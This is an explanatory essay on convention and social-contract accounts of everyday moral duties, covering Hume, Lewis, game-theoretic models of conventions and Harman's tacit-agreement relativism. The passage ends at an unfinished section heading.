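# Morality as implicit rules and shared expectations: convention and social-contract accounts of everyday ethics

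## What it means to say that everyday duties rest on implicit rules

Conventionalism about morality is the view that many everyday duties come from rules and expectations that people share, mostly without having written them down or voted on them. It is related to social-contract theory, which traces moral or political duties to a real or imagined agreement. David Hume gave the first systematic analysis of convention in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), and he used it to explain property, justice, promising and government. Philosophers still disagree about how much of morality can be explained by convention and what kind of explanation it gives.

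The duties in question are ordinary. Suppose Ana has told her friend Ben that she will go with him to an appointment he dreads. On the day, she gets a slightly better option, lunch with an old classmate who is in town. Most people would say that Ana should still go with Ben, and that he could fairly complain if she didn't. Or suppose a driver reaches a crossing just as a pedestrian steps onto it. The driver should brake, even though braking delays the driver by a few seconds and they have never met.

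Ana signed nothing, and she may never have used the word "promise". Traffic law applies to the driver, but few people think that breaking the law is the only thing wrong with running someone over. A conventionalist points to what everyone involved already knows. Ana and Ben both know what people expect of someone who says "I'll come with you", and the driver and the pedestrian both know who gives way at a crossing. In *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, Nieswandt (2018) defines the idea broadly enough to cover most versions of it, as the claim that social practices assign many moral rights and duties and play an important part in justifying them. She writes that a duty of this kind exists as part of a "larger social game".

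### What "game" means

Philosophers often use games as a model for language, law and ethics, as *The Philosophy of Play and Games* observes, but the comparison can mislead. In the 1960s, the British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that the duty to keep promises belongs to a "Promising Game" and would vanish if people decided not to play. That makes promising sound as optional as playing bridge. Mary Midgley replied in her 1974 article *The Game Game* that Hare had misunderstood both promising and games.

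Real games, she argued, are connected to the life around them. If a decree replaced football with lawn tennis, which is not a team game and involves no physical contact, the crowd would either change tennis past recognition or drop it and invent something rougher. Nor does a rule show that the need behind it is weak. A chess player wants the particular activity that the rules of chess make possible, rather than having a general appetite for thinking that the rules hold back.

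Promising is even harder to give up than football, because games themselves may depend on it. Agreeing to play cricket, for example, involves undertaking not to storm off when bowled out. Midgley concluded that institutions require promising, and that anyone who thinks a society could do without it should describe how people there would live. She did allow that the forms promising takes differ from one society to another, which leaves conventionalists a good deal of room. People may need some way to bind themselves but still be able to choose which words or gestures to use.

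When a conventionalist calls promising a game, the word should mean only that rules govern the interaction. The rules determine what a remark or a nod counts as, and what each person may then demand of the other. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, use the word more broadly, for any situation in which each person's result depends partly on what the others do. Neither use implies that the stakes are low. The driver and the pedestrian, for example, are in a game in the game theorist's sense even though one of them could die.

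### The basic concepts

A **coordination problem** is a situation in which each person does best by matching or complementing what the others do, and more than one pattern would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives the example of two people who want to dine together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. In another example, a phone call drops, and the two people can reconnect only if one calls back while the other waits. Each would rather the other paid for the call, so the one who waits gets 2 and the one who calls gets 1. If both wait, or both call and get a busy signal, each gets 0.

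The crossing is a more dangerous version of the dropped call. If the driver and the pedestrian both go, they collide, and if both wait, neither moves. Each would prefer to go first, but would rather go second than have a collision or a standoff. A pattern in which drivers give way to pedestrians would therefore work, and so would one in which pedestrians give way to drivers.

Cars giving way to pedestrians and pedestrians giving way to cars are each an **equilibrium**, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from the pattern. Where cars give way, a driver who presses on causes a crash, and a pedestrian who hangs back only wastes time. The same holds, with the roles swapped, where pedestrians give way. Nothing in the situation itself determines which pattern people follow.

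A **convention** usually settles which rule people follow. A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have served. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat, who have to pull in time to get anywhere and do so without any explicit agreement. The standard modern example is driving on the right. Eating and sleeping are regularities but not conventions, since people don't do them because they expect others to. In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis used game theory to define the idea exactly.

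A convention also depends on what people know about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Once one of them says it out loud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Philosophers call this **common knowledge**. The entry also describes a pedestrian who holds up traffic by crossing against a red light she hadn't noticed. Coordination failed because the motorists knew the state of the light and she didn't. Some philosophers doubt that conventions need the endless series, since real people rarely think more than a few steps into it. But a driver still needs some confidence that the person at the kerb understands the situation the same way.

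Ana, by contrast, would do slightly better, at least for that afternoon, by accepting the lunch invitation and letting Ben down while he keeps his side of things. Coordination alone therefore gives her no reason to keep hers. She is instead subject to a **social norm**, a rule people follow because they think others follow it and think others believe they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes social norms from conventions by self-interest. Following a convention serves a person's immediate interest, because she already wants to fit in with the others, while following a social norm almost never does.

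Cristina Bicchieri, whose account that entry sets out, divides the beliefs behind a norm into two kinds. Ana has an *empirical expectation* if she believes that enough people turn up when they have said they would. She has a *normative expectation* if she believes that enough people think she ought to turn up, and perhaps would hold it against her if she didn't. Someone who prefers to conform when she holds both beliefs no longer sees an advantage in defecting, so the norm has changed what she wants. Without those beliefs, the temptation to defect returns. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is widespread but involves no norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

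A norm can also exist where hardly anyone is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid having to share their prey. They would have had no reason to do this if nobody had held a rule that prey should be shared.

A **tacit agreement** is one that people show by their conduct rather than state in words. When Ana said she would come, they didn't discuss what would excuse her. Both probably assumed that a fever would and a nicer lunch would not. If their friends behave the same way year after year, that is some evidence of an understanding between them. John Locke gave tacit agreement an important role in his political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, the persistent difficulty is to say in exactly which respects things are *as if* people had agreed,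 when they hadn't.

A **hypothetical agreement** is what people would agree to under specified conditions, whether or not they ever did. The driver and the pedestrian could not have negotiated before they met, but we can still ask which rule for crossings they would have accepted without knowing who would be on foot that day. Answering that question requires an argument about what people have reason to accept, because evidence about how they behave doesn't settle it. The answer also depends heavily on the conditions specified.

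### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Morality is conventional" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

**Conventions explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do.** This is a claim for psychology and anthropology, and it has good support. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, by Kelly, Westra and Setman, describes how people pick up the norms of their local community from an early age and enforce them on others, even when the rules are not explicit. Ana presumably learned what "I'll come with you" commits her to in the way she learned to talk. But explaining where a belief came from leaves open whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense of "morality" from a normative one, and the claim about conventions uses the descriptive sense. A society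 may teach its children that runaway slaves must go back to their owners, which explains why people there believe in such a duty even though none exists.

**Conventions determine what a more general duty requires in a given place.** *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* (Monti, 2023) uses the example of driving on the left. Everyone has a duty not to endanger other people's lives, and that duty doesn't come from any convention. Where the convention is to keep right, driving on the left endangers lives, so people there have a duty not to do it. The convention, like ice on the road, changes which actions are dangerous. Reliance similarly changes which actions are harmful. If Ben turned down his sister's offer to come because he was counting on Ana, Ana's failure to show up leaves him worse off than if she had said nothing, and a general duty not to harm people covers that.

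Even someone who thinks morality is the same everywhere can accept this claim. The claim also allows a convention to create duties to act against that convention. Monti notes that in a society that returns runaway slaves, someone whose friend has escaped has a duty to keep quiet about where he is, because of what others would do with the information.

**Conventions make acts obligatory.** This is the ambitious claim, and philosophers disagree about it. Nieswandt defends a version of it. If a rule of a justified practice requires a person to do something given a certain fact, then the person must do it *because of that fact*. Ana must go because she told Ben she would. The practice must be justified, but that is part of the background, like the existence of dollars and banks when someone owes a friend a transfer of $100.

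Nieswandt compares promising to football. Football has an offside rule because the game is duller without it, but a particular goal is disallowed because the player was offside, even if the goal was exciting. Similarly, the usefulness of promising is a reason to have the practice, but Ana's reason to go is that she said she would. Nieswandt thinks this also correctly identifies who is wronged. If Ana's duty came directly from the general benefits of promising, her failure to go would wrong everyone who shares in those benefits, but the person with the complaint is plainly Ben. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) addresses Ben's side with a principle of legitimate expectations, under which people who take part in a cooperative practice have a claim to the benefits its rules specify.

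One objection is that a convention alone gives people little reason to do what it requires. There must be a further reason, such as avoiding harm or repaying others for their efforts, and that reason, rather than the convention, then seems to explain the duty. Monti takes this puzzle seriously but still thinks that some duties rest on convention alone. He argues partly that a habit would guide people's expectations just as well as a convention does, yet some patterns bind only once people start holding each other to them. He also points out that most conventions bind even a person who announces that she will not comply. Something similar seems true of Ana. If she tells Ben a week ahead that she doesn't feel bound by what she said, he may stop counting on her, but few people would think she had freed herself from the duty. Monti admits that these observations aren't conclusive. He proposes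 that people are sometimes answerable to one another because they hold one another answerable, with no deeper reason.

Manners make the difficulty sharper. If a circle of friends has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner, someone who never sends one has done something wrong under that convention, though perhaps nothing immoral. Some philosophers count such lapses as moral failings. Laura Valentini argues that following social conventions is a way of respecting other people's agency. *Doing What's Done* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls this approach "assimilationism" and finds it strained. If the post is right, a defender of the ambitious claim has to explain why the rule Ana would break yields a moral duty and the rule about thank-you notes doesn't. Nieswandt suggests that human beings need some practices, including promising, in order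 to live well.

One of the claims can also be true and another false in the same case. Convention quite plausibly settles whether the driver or the pedestrian goes first, but it is much less plausible that convention makes it wrong to run the pedestrian over.

### Four families of view and two rivals

Theories of *convention*, following Hume and Lewis, hold that the rules behind everyday duties grow out of repeated dealings in which each person benefits from following a pattern that the others follow. Theories of *tacit agreement*, of which Gilbert Harman's is the best known, hold that moral duties depend on an understanding actual people have reached through their conduct, so duties can vary from group to group. Theories of *hypothetical agreement* base duties on what people would accept under suitable conditions. One kind, contractarianism, bases them on rules that self-interested people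 would agree to for mutual advantage. The other, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Theories of *joint commitment*, which Margaret Gilbert developed, hold that people can commit themselves together, as Ana and Ben perhaps did, and that neither can then cancel the commitment alone.

Rival theories base duty on something other than shared rules. According to theories of *fixed principles*, some acts, such as breaking faith or injuring the innocent, are wrong whatever rules the people nearby share. According to theories of *best outcomes*, Ana should go, and the driver should brake, because doing so, or living by rules that require it, makes things go better overall. Philosophers often count theories that favour the most beneficial rules as conventionalist. Nieswandt argues that they aren't, because they justify Ana's duty by the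 good that promising does and give what she said to Ben only a secondary role.

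## Conventions of common interest: Hume, Lewis and game theory

Hume's theory of convention began with a puzzle about honesty. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he asked what motive a borrower has for repaying a loan, apart from the thought that repaying is honest. Self-interest alone would lead him to keep the money. Concern for the public can't be the motive, because he still owes the money if the loan was secret and the public has no stake in it. Kindness to the lender can't be the motive either, because the lender may be a miser or an enemy. And it is circular to say that repayment is good because of its motive if that motive is only the wish to do what is good. Hume concluded that the sense of justice comes from upbringing and human conventions.

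Hume used "justice" to mean mainly respect for property and agreements. He didn't think all of morality worked this way. Parents naturally care about their children, and ordinary humanity moves people to relieve suffering whether or not there is a rule about it.

### Hume on property and exchange

In Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, each can see that the other shares his interest in getting across. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume called this a general sense of common interest, which people express to one another and which leads them to follow rules. He thought a promise couldn't explain the first conventions because promising itself depends on convention.

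Property solves a harder problem than rowing. Hume divided the good things people have into three kinds. Nobody can take away peace of mind. Someone can injure another's body, but doesn't gain its strength or health by doing so. But a thief can take possessions intact, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone. Generosity is only a limited remedy, since people direct most of it at family and friends, and a man may rob strangers for his children's sake. Property would lose its point if goods were plentiful or people were generous to everyone. People don't divide up the air, which is plentiful, and close friends stop keeping track of what belongs to whom.

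The remedy is for each person to leave others in possession of what they have, provided they do the same for him. In Hume's account, this rule grows slowly, without a meeting at which everyone accepts it, as people suffer the trouble that breaking it causes and become more confident that their neighbours have learned the same lesson.

A single act of justice can do harm. If a good man returns a great fortune to a miser, the public is worse off, and the good man may be too. Hume claims that the whole scheme of justice benefits everyone, but works only if people follow its general rules without reconsidering them in each case. Each person's benefit also depends on others following the rules, so someone who respected property where nobody else did would lose by it.

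In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume then turned to exchanges in which one person has to act before the other. "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow," one farmer tells another. Both would gain if they worked together on both days. But they don't care about each other, and whoever helps first has to rely on the other's gratitude. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

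These farmers can cooperate without becoming kinder, as long as they expect to go on dealing with each other or with people who hear how they behave. The first farmer helps because he foresees that the second will return the service to get more help later. The second, who already has his corn in, returns it because he foresees the consequences of refusing. Hume thought that people also invented a form of words, the promise, by which speakers risk not being trusted again if they fail to do what they said.

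This explains why people set up the rules, but Hume asked separately why they think it *wrong* to break them. In a small group, each person can see that a breach threatens an arrangement he needs, so interest is enough to make him keep the rules. In a tribe or a nation the connection is harder to see, and someone tempted by a quick gain easily forgets it. But people still notice when others' injustice hurts them. Even when the injustice happens far away, they sympathise with the victims and dislike it, and for Hume that dislike is why they judge it a vice. They then extend the judgement to their own conduct. Parents teach it to children, and concern for reputation strengthens it. Politicians encourage it too, although Hume denied that they could have created it, since the word "dishonourable" would mean nothing to people with no moral feelings.

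So interest comes first and moral approval follows. If Hume is right, Ana's unease about letting Ben down is a genuine moral feeling, even though people would not have developed such feelings if they hadn't gained by relying on one another.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis took up the subject because of a problem about language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but W. V. Quine and others had pointed out that people couldn't have agreed on the first words without already having a language to agree in. In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) tried to explain how a convention could exist without any agreement. He used the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games to develop a theory that he described as along the lines of Hume's. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Robert Sugden, an economist who has since developed the subject, calls Lewis's book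 the founding text of the modern theory.

The definition concerns a group of people who repeatedly face the same kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in five clauses, applied here to driving on the right in the United States.

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. Drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver coming up to a blind bend expects any oncoming car to be on its own right.
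3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers care little which side they use, and a great deal about not meeting someone head-on.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do. If all but one of the drivers keep right, they want the last one to keep right too, and so does the last one.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. Keeping left would serve, as it does in Britain and did in Sweden until 1967.

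It must also be common knowledge that all five clauses hold.

The fourth clause requires more than an equilibrium, since people in an equilibrium might still be pleased if *others* deviated. Lewis imagines party guests who want to dress like the majority but also want a few badly dressed people to sneer at. If everyone wears a dinner jacket, no one regrets his own choice, but the nasty ones wish their enemies had worn something else. Lewis doesn't count that as a convention.

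The fifth clause captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. The alternatives need not be equally good, and something else may also support the one people follow. American police will stop a driver who keeps left, for example, but Lewis points out that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left he would drive there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

A convention can begin in several ways and then keep itself going. Local phone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, used to cut out after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. In another of his examples, four campers agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never made it has replaced one of them. Each still searches in a different direction, because he knows from past practice that he will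 have the ground to himself.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the definition. Lewis himself relaxed it to allow occasional exceptions, since a few people do drive on the wrong side of the road. The requirement of common knowledge has been more controversial. The economist Ken Binmore objects in *Conventions* (2008) that it would make new conventions almost impossible in a large society. Tyler Burge describes an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that no language but theirs is possible. He argues that they still speak it by convention, even though they don't know there is an alternative. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, also argues that Lewis requires people to understand their own situation too well, and proposes treating conventions as rules that promote some goal by coordinating what people do. These criticisms mainly concern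 how much people must know about their own conventions, and they don't undermine Hume's basic idea.

Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms. Suppose a driver moves to the left for no good reason. The other drivers reasonably expected him to keep right and wanted him to do so. He has also acted against his own preferences, since he doesn't want a crash either. Breaking a convention therefore usually disappoints other people's reasonable expectations, and they respond with reproach or distrust. The argument assumes that, other things being equal, people ought to do what answers both to their own preferences and to everyone else's, a premise that no convention supplies. Margaret Gilbert objects that the argument shows only that conventions often acquire normative force, not that they have it by nature.

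### The farmers as a repeated game

Hume's rowers fit Lewis's definition, but his farmers don't. Suppose a farmer gains 3 from receiving help at harvest and loses 1 by giving it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the farmer's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Farmer refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

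If the neighbour helps, the farmer gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the neighbour refuses, the farmer gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. So the farmer does better by refusing either way, and so does the neighbour. They end up with 0 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had helped. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It isn't a coordination problem, because in a single season helping is never the best reply, even to someone who helps.

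Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each harvest there is some chance, p, that the two will face each other again next year. Each farmer helps until the other refuses, and after that never helps again. A farmer who keeps helping gets 2 every season for as long as the relationship lasts. Counting each future season by the chance that it happens, that comes to 2 + 2p + 2p² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − p). A farmer who refuses gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

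2/(1 − p) ≥ 3, which means p ≥ 1/3.

This requirement is quite low, since with a one-in-three chance of another season each time, the relationship lasts only a season and a half on average. In general, the chance of another round must be at least the loss from helping divided by the gain from being helped.

Hume's farmers take turns rather than acting at the same time, so the one whose corn is already in has the greater temptation. He can save 1 by staying at home, but he then loses 2 in each later season, a loss worth 2p/(1 − p) to him now. The loss is at least as large as the saving when p is, again, at least 1/3.

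Never helping again after one refusal is harsh, since a farmer who stayed at home with a fever might lose his neighbour's help for life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden describes a milder rule in which people cooperate, punish a lapse for a fixed number of rounds, and then cooperate again. Someone who lapses by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. If the punishment lasts one season, a farmer who refuses to help gains 1 this year, but next year he helps a neighbour who doesn't help him and gets −1 instead of 2. The loss of 3 is enough to offset the gain of 1 if p is at least 1/3, so the milder rule is as stable here as the harsh one. Sugden's example is two academics who swap houses each summer and are tempted to leave them in a mess.

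Repetition makes exchange possible but doesn't guarantee it, because refusing to help is also an equilibrium. A farmer who expects his neighbour never to help has no reason to start. The future also has to be open-ended. If both farmers know that the tenth harvest will be their last, neither has a selfish reason to help in the tenth. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so neither has a selfish reason to help in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest.

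### Two parties at a crossing

Suppose the driver and the pedestrian reach the crossing at about the same time. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 0. A collision causes a total loss of 10. If they split both that loss and the value of going first equally, each ends up with (2 − 10)/2 = −4. Unlike in the standoff described in the first section, if both hold back, one of them soon goes. Each is equally likely to go first, so holding back together is worth an average of 1 to each. The driver's result is listed first.

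| | Pedestrian pushes ahead | Pedestrian holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver pushes ahead** | −4, −4 | 2, 0 |
| **Driver holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the *hawk-dove game*. Without a convention, neither party knows what the other will do. Let q be the chance that the other party pushes ahead. Pushing ahead is then worth 2(1 − q) − 4q on average, or 2 − 6q, while holding back is worth 1 − q. The two are equal when q is 1/5. People will push more often if q is below that and less often if it is above, so the behaviour settles where each pushes ahead 20% of the time and averages 0.8. Both push at once in 4% of meetings, and each collision leaves the pair with 10 less than the 2 they could have shared, an average loss of 0.4 per meeting.

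Suppose everyone follows the rule "first to arrive goes first". Someone who arrives first half the time gets 2 on those occasions and 0 on the others, so averages 1. Nobody gains by breaking the rule. The second to arrive would get −4 instead of 0 by pushing ahead, and the first to arrive would get 1 instead of 2 by holding back. The order of arrival works rather like a coin toss that both can see, and so do traffic lights.

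"Vehicles always go first" is exactly as stable, because the penalties for departing alone are the same as before. A pedestrian who breaks the rule gets −4 instead of 0, and a driver who breaks it gets 1 instead of 2. But the driver now gets 2 every time and the pedestrian gets 0.

None of these rules meets Lewis's fourth clause. The second person to arrive at the crossing holds back, but would be glad if the first did too, since he would then get a payoff of 1. Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop the clause and count any such self-sustaining rule as a convention. Vanderschraaf points out that this definition is closer to Hume's account, in which property owners would often be pleased if a neighbour failed to claim his own property.

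### How such rules arise

In Sugden's explanation, the convention arises without a planner. Suppose that, by chance, people who arrive first have been pushing ahead 21% of the time and people who arrive second 19% of the time. Pushing is the better choice only if the other person pushes less than one time in five, so those who arrive first now do slightly better by pushing and those who arrive second by holding back. As people notice this and adjust, the gap widens, which gives them more reason to adjust, until the first to arrive always goes ahead. Sugden explains property in the same way, through the rule that the person in possession fights and the challenger gives in. Once most people follow a rule like this, the few who try another do worse and give it up.

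The same process could have started from some other difference between the parties, such as height or age. Sugden follows Schelling and Lewis in thinking that people settle on whatever stands out to them. When Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without having arranged it, most chose noon at Grand Central Station, though the logic of the problem gave them no reason to prefer the station to anywhere else.

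Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who applies evolutionary theory to games, thinks that chance can select a convention without salience. He uses a model called *replicator dynamics*, in which a way of acting becomes more common if it does better than average and less common if it does worse. Simulated populations arrive at conventions of property and simple signalling without anything standing out to anyone, and where a population ends up depends on the mixture of behaviours it happened to start with. Sugden replies that people who learn from experience still need a shared sense of which patterns to carry forward. Suppose that in every past meeting the party who went first had both arrived first and come from the right. In the next meeting, one party arrives first and the other comes from the right. "First to arrive" and "from the right" fit the past meetings equally well, so the parties will collide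 unless they generalise in the same way.

Another worry is that the model comes from biology, where successful animals leave more offspring, while people choose according to their beliefs and desires. Its defenders answer that people imitate what works, and that much of social life needs no deeper reasoning. They have some experimental support from a 2018 study, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Justin Bruner and colleagues found that small groups playing signalling games behaved much as replicator dynamics predicts. But conventions about who gets how much involve a conflict of interest that simple signalling games lack.

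Skyrms took up that conflict in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his example, two people come upon a cake to which neither has any special claim, and each names the share he wants. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Skyrms simulated large populations in which each member always made the same demand, measured in tenths of the cake. Each run began with a random mixture of demands, and demands that earned more than average became more common. In a little over 60% of runs, everyone ended up demanding half. Most of the others settled into a mixture of greedy people who demanded six tenths and modest people who demanded four.

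A simple case, in which people can demand only a third, a half or two thirds of a cake, helps show why the unequal mixtures last. Suppose half the population demands two thirds and the other half demands one third. A modest person always gets a third. A greedy person gets two thirds from a modest partner and nothing from another greedy one, so also averages a third. A newcomer who demands half gets it from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, so she averages a quarter, less than everyone else. The population therefore stays unequal, even though a third of the cake is wasted on average.

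Skyrms then dropped the assumption that people meet entirely at random. In the revised model, each person meets someone of the same type with probability e and otherwise meets anyone. The mix of greedy and modest people adjusts until a greedy person still meets a modest partner half the time. A newcomer who asks for half also meets a modest partner half the time, and she meets her own kind with probability e, so she averages ½ × (½ + e). This is more than the third that the others average once e exceeds 1/6, and equal division then replaces the unequal mixture. It is less clear whether real people sort themselves this way. Fair-minded people have a reason to seek each other out, but greedy people have just as much reason to look for modest partners.

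In *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore gives fairness a more active role, as a way of choosing among equilibria. A repeated game usually has many equilibria, some better for one person and some better for another, and a group that had to fight over every new arrangement would waste much of what it could gain. He suggests that ideas of fairness evolved to help people settle on one equilibrium quickly. People imagine that they don't know which position in the arrangement they will occupy, a device the philosopher John Rawls called the *original position*. Binmore traces it to food-sharing among hunters, none of whom knew who would be lucky next. He thinks that everyone shares this basic procedure, and that culture supplies the scale for comparing one person's gain with another's. *Conventions* makes a related comparison with Noam Chomsky's argument that all human languages share an underlying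 structure. Binmore warns there that culture can't make just anything into a convention.

Imagined ignorance alone doesn't favour either rule at the crossing. Someone who didn't know whether she would be driving or walking would expect 1 on average from "vehicles always go first", since she has an even chance of getting 2 or 0, and she would also expect 1 from "first to arrive". Binmore adds that no outside power enforces bargains of this kind. A person who finds that she is always on foot has no reason to respect the imaginary draw that put her there, and can ask for a new one. This favours a rule under which each party does about equally well in the position they actually hold, such as "first to arrive". "Vehicles first" would be much easier to accept if the same people drove on some days and walked on others.

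### Stability does not show fairness

One objection to the whole approach is that an unfair rule can persist because nobody gains by breaking it alone. The worked examples support this objection, since the greedy and modest cake-eaters are stable, and so is the crossing where pedestrians always wait. A convention need not even be good for anyone in particular. Lewis counts it as a convention when hunters each catch rabbits because a stag hunt fails if one person leaves, even though they would all eat better if they hunted stag together.

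Differences in power make this worse. In the crossing game, a collision hurts both parties equally, but a real car protects its driver. The driver gets 0 if he holds back while the pedestrian pushes ahead. If a collision left him with more than that, he would do better to push ahead whatever she did, and "Vehicles always go first" would be the only stable rule. In his later *Enquiry*, Hume accepted an even harsher consequence. He wrote that if rational creatures lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt, humans should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice.

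A conventionalist who only wants to explain where moral beliefs come from can accept all this, but the objection is a problem for anyone who says the convention makes it the pedestrian's *duty* to wait.

Hume answered that even a bad share of a settled society beats a life without rules. That may give the pedestrian a reason to prefer "vehicles first" to constant collisions, since the driver gains 2 without killing her. But it gives her no reason to prefer that rule to "first to arrive", which prevents collisions just as well. On the numbers above, she would even do better with no convention, averaging 0.8 instead of the 0 she gets under "vehicles first". Hume's claim that everyone gains from the established rules is therefore false of some stable rules.

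Binmore's reply is better, because it lets people criticise one equilibrium by comparing it with another. But they make that comparison using their society's standards for weighing people's gains against each other, and on Binmore's own account these standards slowly adjust to the balance of power. A society that has long treated walkers as unimportant may come to count their delays for less, and then "vehicles always go first" will look fair to its members. A critic who says they are mistaken needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from their convention.

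### The sensible knave

Hume raised the other objection himself. In the conclusion of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that the virtues generally serve the interests of the person who has them, but admitted that justice might be an exception. A "sensible knave" agrees that society needs property and honest dealing, and he nearly always follows the rules. But now and then he sees a chance to cheat that will add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably damaging the system, and he takes it.

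The farmers' case shows how he reasons. Suppose each season has a nine-in-ten chance of being followed by another, so the future exchange of help is worth 18 to him. Pretending to have a bad back saves him 1. If his neighbour is certain to find out, pretending would be foolish. But if the chance of discovery is less than one in eighteen, the expected loss is smaller than the saving, and he gains by pretending. The equilibrium argument relied on people noticing who had failed to help, so it gives no reason against cheating that they can't detect.

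Hume's first reply appeals to the feelings of an honest person, who dislikes treachery too much for money to make up for it. He adds that knaves are worse at cheating than they think. They mean to cheat only in moderation, but a tempting opportunity leads them too far, and nobody trusts them again. Finally, even a knave who is never caught has traded his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauty of nature, cost almost nothing.

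The warning about overconfidence is sensible advice for most people, but it doesn't answer the knave who really is careful. The other replies depend on his caring about his own integrity. Hume saw this, and wrote that it would be difficult to find an answer that satisfies a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), considers it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer. David Gauthier tried to show that the knave is mistaken even by the standard of his own interest.

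Hume can still say that the knave acts wrongly, because he separated the motive for obeying a rule from the approval and blame that grow up around it. An observer who learned that the knave had faked a bad back would blame him and side with the neighbour who did a day's extra work because of the lie, even though that blame couldn't make the knave care. The objection therefore defeats only the claim that everyone always has a self-interested reason to be honest.

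## Tacit agreement among actual people: Harman's account

Hume was willing to blame the sensible knave even though the blame would not move him. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that if someone has no concern at all for the rules he breaks, we can call him a cheat or an enemy, but we can't properly say that he *ought* to have acted differently. He defended this view in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975; Spanish translation, *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* names Harman and David Wong as the most prominent contemporary defenders of relativism, usually understood as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group of people.

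Harman held that morality arises when a group of people reach a tacit understanding about their relations with one another. He compared "wrong" to "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. Similarly, he argued, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, and there is no further question about whether it is simply wrong.

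### Agreement as shared intention

People have an agreement, in Harman's sense, when each of them intends to follow a plan or a set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. They don't have to say anything or even be aware of the intention, since Harman counts habits and dispositions as intentions. Ana has agreed in this sense if she is disposed to turn up when she has said she will, and assumes that her friends are too. She didn't agree on a particular date, because her agreement consists in having the intention and lasts as long as she has it. Someone who lacks the intention is not part of the agreement.

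Harman applied the thesis only to what he called *inner judgments*, which are judgments that a person ought or ought not to do something, or that it is right or wrong of him to do it. He did not apply it to judgments that a person is evil or that an institution is unjust.

He also separated the moral "ought" from other uses of the word. Detectives waiting for a hired killer may say he ought to arrive soon, meaning they expect him to. They may say he ought to use the back door, meaning this would be the rational way to do the job. Someone else may say people ought not to kill each other, meaning it is terrible that they do. None of these remarks implies that the killer has a moral reason to stop.

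According to Harman, an inner judgment does imply that the person has such a reason. It usually also shows that the speaker endorses the reason and assumes that the listeners do. He wrote the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

A is the agent, D is a type of act, C is the set of considerations in view, and M is the agent's motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given C and M, the best reasons support A's doing D. In "Ana ought to go with Ben", A is Ana, D is going to the appointment, and M is the intention to keep one's word, which she shares with Ben and their friends. If C is only the fact that she told him she would go, the judgment leaves open what she ought to do all things considered.

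Every moral theory allows for C, the considerations behind a judgment. A man ought to attend a board meeting, considering that he promised to, but ought to go to a funeral, considering that he is the only surviving relative. Only M, the motivating attitudes, makes the theory relativist. Speakers sometimes refer to motives they don't share, as when a spy tells the friend who caught him that, as a citizen, the friend ought to turn him in, but that he hopes the friend won't.

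Harman assumed that all reasons for action come from a person's goals, desires and intentions, and much of his account depends on this assumption. Followers of Kant reject it because they think reason alone can give anyone a motive. Harman said he was setting their view aside without refuting it.

### Visitors who don't care about us

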